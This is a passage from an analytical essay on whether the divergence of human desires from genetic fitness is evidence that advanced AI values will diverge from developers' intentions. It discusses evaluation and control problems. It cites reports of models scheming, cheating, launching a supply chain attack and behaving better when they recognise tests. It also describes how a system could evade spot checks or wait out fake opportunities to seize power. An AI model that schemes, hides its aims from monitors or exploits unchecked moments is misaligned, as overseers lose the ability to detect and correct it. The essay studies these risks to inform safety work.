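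Both results can be true, because the two tests offered very different options. Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, and Sol about one per 740 if it faced the same number of tasks. If we add tasks like AISI's, in which a supply chain attack is possible and would help, Astra still misbehaves less often than Sol overall as long as these make up fewer than about one task in 320. Astra's misbehaviour, though rarer, could do much more damage, because a successful supply chain attack is much worse than most things an office assistant can do wrong.

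The argument about new options predicts this pattern of better behaviour where options are ordinary and worse behaviour where they are unusual and powerful. But AISI based its scenario on earlier incidents, looking for behaviour it already had reason to expect, so its rates don't measure how Astra behaves across unusual situations in general. OpenAI's results have the opposite weakness. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

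Astra and Sol are different models with separate training, so even if Astra was more willing to attack, this would not show that greater ability had exposed an existing disposition. Comparing them is more like comparing two women who grew up in different families than following one woman before and after she gets the pill. OpenAI's training may have increased both Astra's drive to finish its task and its skill at doing so.

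It is also uncertain whether the attacks were defections. If Astra's training rewarded solving security challenges and seldom penalized going out of scope, an attack that helped solve the challenge served the training target. Astra would then resemble the traffic agent that left a car on the ramp. If the training did penalize going out of scope, and Astra had learned to stay in bounds only where its trainers checked, it would be closer to the agent that ran past the coin.

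## What the human case supports about AI

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, their agent ran past it to the end of the level. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more capable AI systems to treat kindness in a similar way. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that if AIs come to care about kindness in anything like the way people care about genetic fitness, the AIs will eventually invent things that are to kindness what birth control is to fitness.

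Suppose developers reward a system whenever someone it has helped thanks it, and it comes to value grateful conversations. While helping people is the only way to have these conversations, it behaves kindly. Later it becomes able to create artificial characters who thank it all day. If grateful conversations are all it wants, it no longer has a reason to help anyone.

This inference needs five premises, and the human evidence supports some of them much better than others.

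| Premise | What the human case contributes |
|---|---|
| Training leaves the system valuing proxies for kindness | One example of proxies, produced by a rather different process |
| The system gains options that serve the proxies without kindness | Good support, since people looked for such options and invented them |
| It takes those options | Good support, although most people still have children |
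| Nobody corrects it in time | Little support, since evolution could not notice a problem |
| The result is terrible for people | Mixed support, since some things that people value as proxies do very well |

The DNA treatment shows why support for the last premise is mixed. In that story the DNA disappears, but the children are healthy and their parents love them. Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity in the position of the DNA. If a system came to value the people it helps, and not just their thanks, we would be more like the children. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the hope that a few AIs out of many might, by chance, care about us a little. They expect an outcome worse than their best case, in which such AIs might keep some people on a small preserve and use nearly everything else for something pointless.

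Carlsmith doubts that a system's values have to be exactly right to be safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. It might still be honest whenever it matters, just as two honest people can disagree about a strange hypothetical. He thinks small errors in a system's values do more damage when the system tries to maximize something than when it only rules out certain actions. For example, a program with a slightly wrong idea of cats may recognize an unfamiliar cat but fail badly at drawing the most catlike picture possible.

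So it matters whether the system tries to produce kindness in large amounts or treats it as a limit on what it will do. Contraception resembles the first case, because it lets people get more of something they enjoy. A system that simply refuses to deceive people, however, gains nothing from artificial characters it doesn't deceive. It might still find a harmful plan that involves no deception, which Carlsmith treats as one of the main difficulties with relying on such limits.

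### Pope's case against the evolution analogy

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most animals pass on only their genes, so everything they have learned is lost when they die. But brains learn far faster than genes change. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation had learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

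Evolution runs a learner for a billion steps, deletes it and makes one small change to the design of the next. Developers don't train AI this way. Pope says that to repeat what happened to humans, they would have to build a learner whose own training objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the process that supervises it, and leave it alone. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from those explosions.

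Pope still thinks that AI progress could suddenly speed up, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and to leave room for experiments. He considers data gathering the riskier of the two, because models get their values mostly from their data.

He also disputes the comparison between the forager and the modern woman. Brains keep learning throughout life, so he regards people in the two environments as separate training runs. On this view, the human case shows two systems that turned out differently because they learned from different experiences, rather than one trained system behaving differently in a new situation.

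This is a good objection to comparing people fifty thousand years apart, but it doesn't apply to all the human evidence. Millions of women who had grown up without the pill started taking it in the 1960s, and adult Efe took up tobacco soon after it reached them. In both cases, people had largely formed their values before the new option arrived.

These examples don't answer another part of Pope's argument. Selection shaped which experiences a brain finds rewarding, but the brain itself learns from things like pleasure, pain and surprise, none of which measures fitness. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was rewarded for getting the coin. The human case is therefore more like a developer choosing a poor reward than a system learning the wrong goal from a good one. Developers often choose poor rewards, but they can look for the mistake and fix it.

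One critic replied that the learner only has to outpace its supervisor in the ways that matter, not be billions of times more powerful. The critic also thinks that AI systems doing AI research or producing training data would be quite similar to human culture. Finally, the critic thinks the title of Pope's essay goes too far. If human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years, and people were now consciously trying to spread their genes, that would have been encouraging evidence about AI, so what actually happened must be at least slightly discouraging.

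A calculation with made-up numbers shows how discouraging the human case should be. Suppose we start at even odds that advanced AI systems' values will diverge badly from what their developers intend. If selection and AI training work alike in the relevant way, the divergence we see in humans has a probability of 0.9 if AI values will diverge and 0.2 if they won't. If they don't work alike, human divergence has a probability of 0.9 either way.

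| Chance that the two processes are alike | Probability that AI values diverge, given the human case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 |

The human case is some evidence about AI unless we are certain that evolution and AI training are unlike. Someone who finds Pope mostly convincing might put the chance that they are alike at 0.1, in which case human history hardly matters. A person who puts it at 0.9 should take human history seriously but would still need other evidence to be nearly certain of disaster.

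### Whether alignment generalizes further than capabilities

Soares wrote in 2022 that capabilities generalize better than alignment. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, thinks the reverse is more likely, because it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Reward models, which score a system's answers during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the system itself. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad to be safe, but it can't learn to build a bridge that way. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of text in which people discuss their values.

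Several of these points are open to dispute. A commenter observes that judging outcomes isn't always easy, since people disagree sharply about whether a given president was good. Another objection is that the hard part is specifying a reward that captures everything people care about, since a model can learn to predict even a bad reward very accurately.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives the opposing case. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so a system that acts smart in training will probably act smart elsewhere, but this preference for simplicity does less to make good behaviour carry over. A smart agent can also notice and fix gaps in its abilities, but it has no similar reason to fix its values. On this view, the main danger is not that the system will misunderstand what its supervisors want.

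Human history is consistent with both sides of the argument. Our ability to judge what serves our genetic fitness has generalized very well, but that ability isn't enough to make us want fitness. A geneticist can work out whether sperm donation, a move abroad or a third child would do most to spread her brother's genes, yet she and her brother may each be content with one child.

Millidge's point is more useful as advice to developers. If a model can judge new situations well, developers can use its judgements to train another system. Selection could never use people's understanding of fitness in this way. But the method works only if the judging model can detect what matters. It can score what a system does or writes, but if the system behaves well for a bad reason, its behaviour may contain nothing to penalise.

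The order in which a mind acquires concepts and desires may also matter. Carlsmith points out that selection couldn't have aimed human desires directly at inclusive genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept. Language models, however, learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before most of the training that shapes how they act. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the system wants. People already had their desires when they learned about genes, so we can learn very little from the human case about what happens when the concept comes first.

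A system could also ask its developers whether artificial characters count as people it has helped, and they could say no, whereas nobody can find out whether translated genes would count as success for evolution. Asking would help only if the question came up in time and the system cared about the answer. Retraining is also much faster than natural selection, but when Anthropic tried to repair a model that had learned to cheat, the model behaved better in conversations and still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

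### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes prefers to compare AI developers with Ev, an imaginary designer of early humans. Ev returns after 100,000 years to find them making choices she didn't foresee. For example, she might have given them a taste for sweetness so that they would eat ripe fruit, and come back to find them drinking cola.

The story avoids some of Pope's objections. Ev chooses what human brains will find rewarding, much as developers choose what to reward. Her humans also change mainly by learning and inventing things, not through further selection. Byrnes noted in 2023 that the language models of the time could not learn on their own the way people can. The story therefore fits AI best if developers leave a system to learn by itself for a long time.

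One objection is that Ev was careless, because she could easily have predicted many of the surprises. Byrnes accepts this and thinks developers might do better, but he isn't convinced they will do well enough. Some surprises were also harder to predict than others. Ev could have foreseen cola, which is only a stronger dose of something she had made people like. She would have found it much harder to predict that some people would give up sex for religious reasons, because that depended on ideas nobody had had yet.

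Another objection is that developers have tools Ev didn't use. They can test a system in a closed environment, study its internal workings, train it to accept correction and supervise what it does. Byrnes takes these tools seriously but doubts they settle the matter.

Suppose Ev had first kept a thousand people on an island for a few years. If she had brought sweets and contraceptives, she would have learned a lot about how people respond to them. But to find out what people would want after inventing writing and science, she would have had to let them invent both, and by then they could probably have built boats and left.

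Regular visits might have helped her more, because if she had come back every ten years, she could have dealt with each surprise while it was still small. Whether developers can do the same depends on how much a system changes between checks. A system that thinks fifty times as fast as a person does ten years of human thinking in about ten weeks.

### Whether tests can offer options before they are real

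Carlsmith thinks thorough testing would have shown quite clearly that ancestral humans didn't value fitness for its own sake, provided they weren't trying to hide it. Ev could have given some women a herb that reliably prevented pregnancy, or asked a mother whether she would exchange the daughter she was raising for ten grandchildren she would never meet. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says an observer who saw people gorging on honeycomb might have had an inkling of their sweet tooth. But he thinks the observer has to know what to look for, and that the difference becomes obvious only when people can make more options for themselves.

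It is safe to offer someone a herb, but not to offer an AI system a real chance to overpower its developers. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), considers this the central problem. Developers need the system to turn down such a chance, but they can't safely test whether it would by giving it one. He thinks confidence is still possible. He is quite sure that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the opportunity, although his friend has never had one. But he knows a great deal about his friend, and about people in general.

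Developers can practise on harmless versions of the problem. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do nearly all its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it extra computing power, but its developers have trained it not to. They want to know whether it will still leave the button alone when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can also leave fans of several other teams out of its training, and then see what it does when it meets them. If it never presses the button, they have good reason to expect that Dolphins fans won't make a difference. But a real chance to seize power may differ from every harmless situation in ways that fans of different teams don't differ from each other.

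He also advises developers not to make a system more capable at the same time as they give it dangerous options. It is easier to predict whether a kind acquaintance will rob you if he gets the chance than to predict what he will do if he also takes a drug that makes him far more intelligent. Making the changes separately at least lets developers retest the improved system before anything important depends on it.

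Developers can also check real work at random. If a system can't tell which tasks they will check, a dangerous opportunity can look just like an ordinary task. Suppose the system misbehaves in one task in a thousand and the developers check 2 per cent of a million tasks. They should catch it about twenty times, which gives them plenty of evidence. But an opportunity to take over may come only once, with a 98 per cent chance that nobody is checking.

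The most direct approach is to make a system believe it has a dangerous option when it doesn't. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on this, because a system more intelligent than they are may recognize the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Researchers might avoid this problem by directly changing the system's internal beliefs about its situation, but that would require a much better understanding of how models work.

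### Models that recognize tests

Models were already recognizing some tests in 2025. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test a way of reducing scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that models' increasing ability to recognize tests complicates the results. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the researchers showed that recognizing a test caused the models to scheme less.

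Suppose that test recognition explains the whole improvement, so that o3 was just as willing to act covertly after the training but never did so when it recognized a test. To bring the rate down from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, it would have had to recognize at least 97 per cent of the tests. That seems like a lot, so the training probably did make o3 somewhat less willing to act covertly. But we can't tell from the overall rates how much of the improvement would remain when the model thought its actions were real.

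The problem remains, as AISI's caveat about its 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra shows. A model can also behave worse because it believes nothing is real, which may have happened in Anthropic's four incidents.

A clean record can be much less informative if the model recognized some of the tests. If a model turns down 3,000 fake opportunities that are just like real ones, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than one in a thousand real ones. If it recognized 2,700 of them as fake, only the other 300 are informative, and we can say only that it would probably accept fewer than one in a hundred. If it recognized all of them, we have learned only how it behaves in tests.

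Developers can also spoil a good test by retraining a system until it passes, which may teach it to hide the behaviour they were looking for. Carlsmith recommends keeping some tests only for checking the result. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because developers who discard every system that fails will still tend to end up with the ones that hide their behaviour best.

### What people and models say they would do

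Researchers can ask a mother whether she would want the DNA treatment for her daughter, and they can ask a model whether it would accept a chance to escape its developers' control. Either answer may be mistaken, but there is more reason to doubt the model's because developers train models on their answers. A model may answer that it would refuse simply because training rewarded that kind of answer.

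People also learn which answers others approve of. A job applicant will say he never steals, even if he has stolen. But nobody has adjusted the mother's brain thousands of times to make her say she doesn't care about chromosomes, and she gains little by lying about an imaginary treatment. We can also compare what many other parents said with what they later did.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares gives an example of a gap between what models say and what they do. If someone asks a model how to treat a user who shows signs of psychosis, it will say that the user should get some sleep and shouldn't be told he is the chosen one. But in actual conversations, Soares says, models have encouraged such users' delusions. If so, ignorance of the right answer can't explain the behaviour. The models could still be failing to recognize the signs in a long conversation, or failing to act on what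 they know, as a person who knows first aid can panic at an accident.

An admission of bad intentions can be more informative than a promise, because training seldom rewards such admissions. Anthropic's cheating model reasoned about hiding its aims, and this reasoning was better evidence than any number of friendly answers would have been. But a model may also say sinister things because it is playing a role or continuing a story.

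Researchers can check what a model says about itself in ways they can't use on a person. They can ask it the same question in ten thousand different ways without its remembering the earlier ones. They can also ask what it would do in a thousand harmless situations, put it in those situations and count how often its predictions were right. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, including about its own faults, its other predictions about itself deserve more trust. However, a model could pass this test and still be dishonest about the one option that matters most.

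Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which most people don't do. But OpenAI says its results with Apollo Research depend on being able to read and trust this reasoning, and Carlsmith notes that it already often does not accurately reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

Researchers can also look for traits inside the model. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans on "persona vectors", internal patterns that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Researchers find these patterns by comparing examples with and without the trait, and can then strengthen or weaken the trait. This gives them a check that doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself, though they still don't fully understand the model's concept of "evil".

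For now, an ordinary person's statement about an ordinary choice is usually more trustworthy than a model's, because we know more about people and have done less to shape their answers. Models' statements could become the more trustworthy ones if researchers get good enough at checking them. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where we trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a person to turn down world domination. He adds that this may be too low a standard, since few of us would want to offer a person that choice either.

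### When the human case should change our expectations

A company might reward an agent for closing customer complaints, test it for a month on ordinary ones, and then let it write its own software, learn from experience and run for a year without further checks. The company would be in much the same position as Ev. Its reward fits several goals, its tests don't distinguish between them, and the agent will have many new options before anyone checks it again. Here the human case should make us think it noticeably more likely that the agent will end up doing something the company didn't want, such as making it hard to complain.

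A second company varies the agent's training so that closing a complaint and helping the customer often require different actions. It tries out new tools in harmless settings first, keeps some tests out of training, and reviews a random sample of the agent's work every day. The agent asks what to do when it meets an unfamiliar case. Human history is a much weaker guide to this agent, because human evolution involved none of these measures. If the agent also keeps behaving well in test situations that it can't distinguish from real ones, that direct evidence should count for more than anything we know about foragers.

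The second company could drift back towards the first company's position. Its agent might learn to recognize the tests, or become so capable that the reviewers can't tell good work from bad. It might also start making important decisions faster than anyone can check them. Each of these changes would make the human case more relevant, even if the agent's record still showed no failures.

The human case can also lower someone's expectation of how far an AI's values will diverge from their target. Someone who thought that any proxy would lose all connection with its target as soon as new options appeared should be surprised by how many people still want children and look after them devotedly. That is some reason to expect partial rather than complete divergence in AI. It is not much comfort if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, partial divergence in a very powerful system would be enough to be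 disastrous for us.
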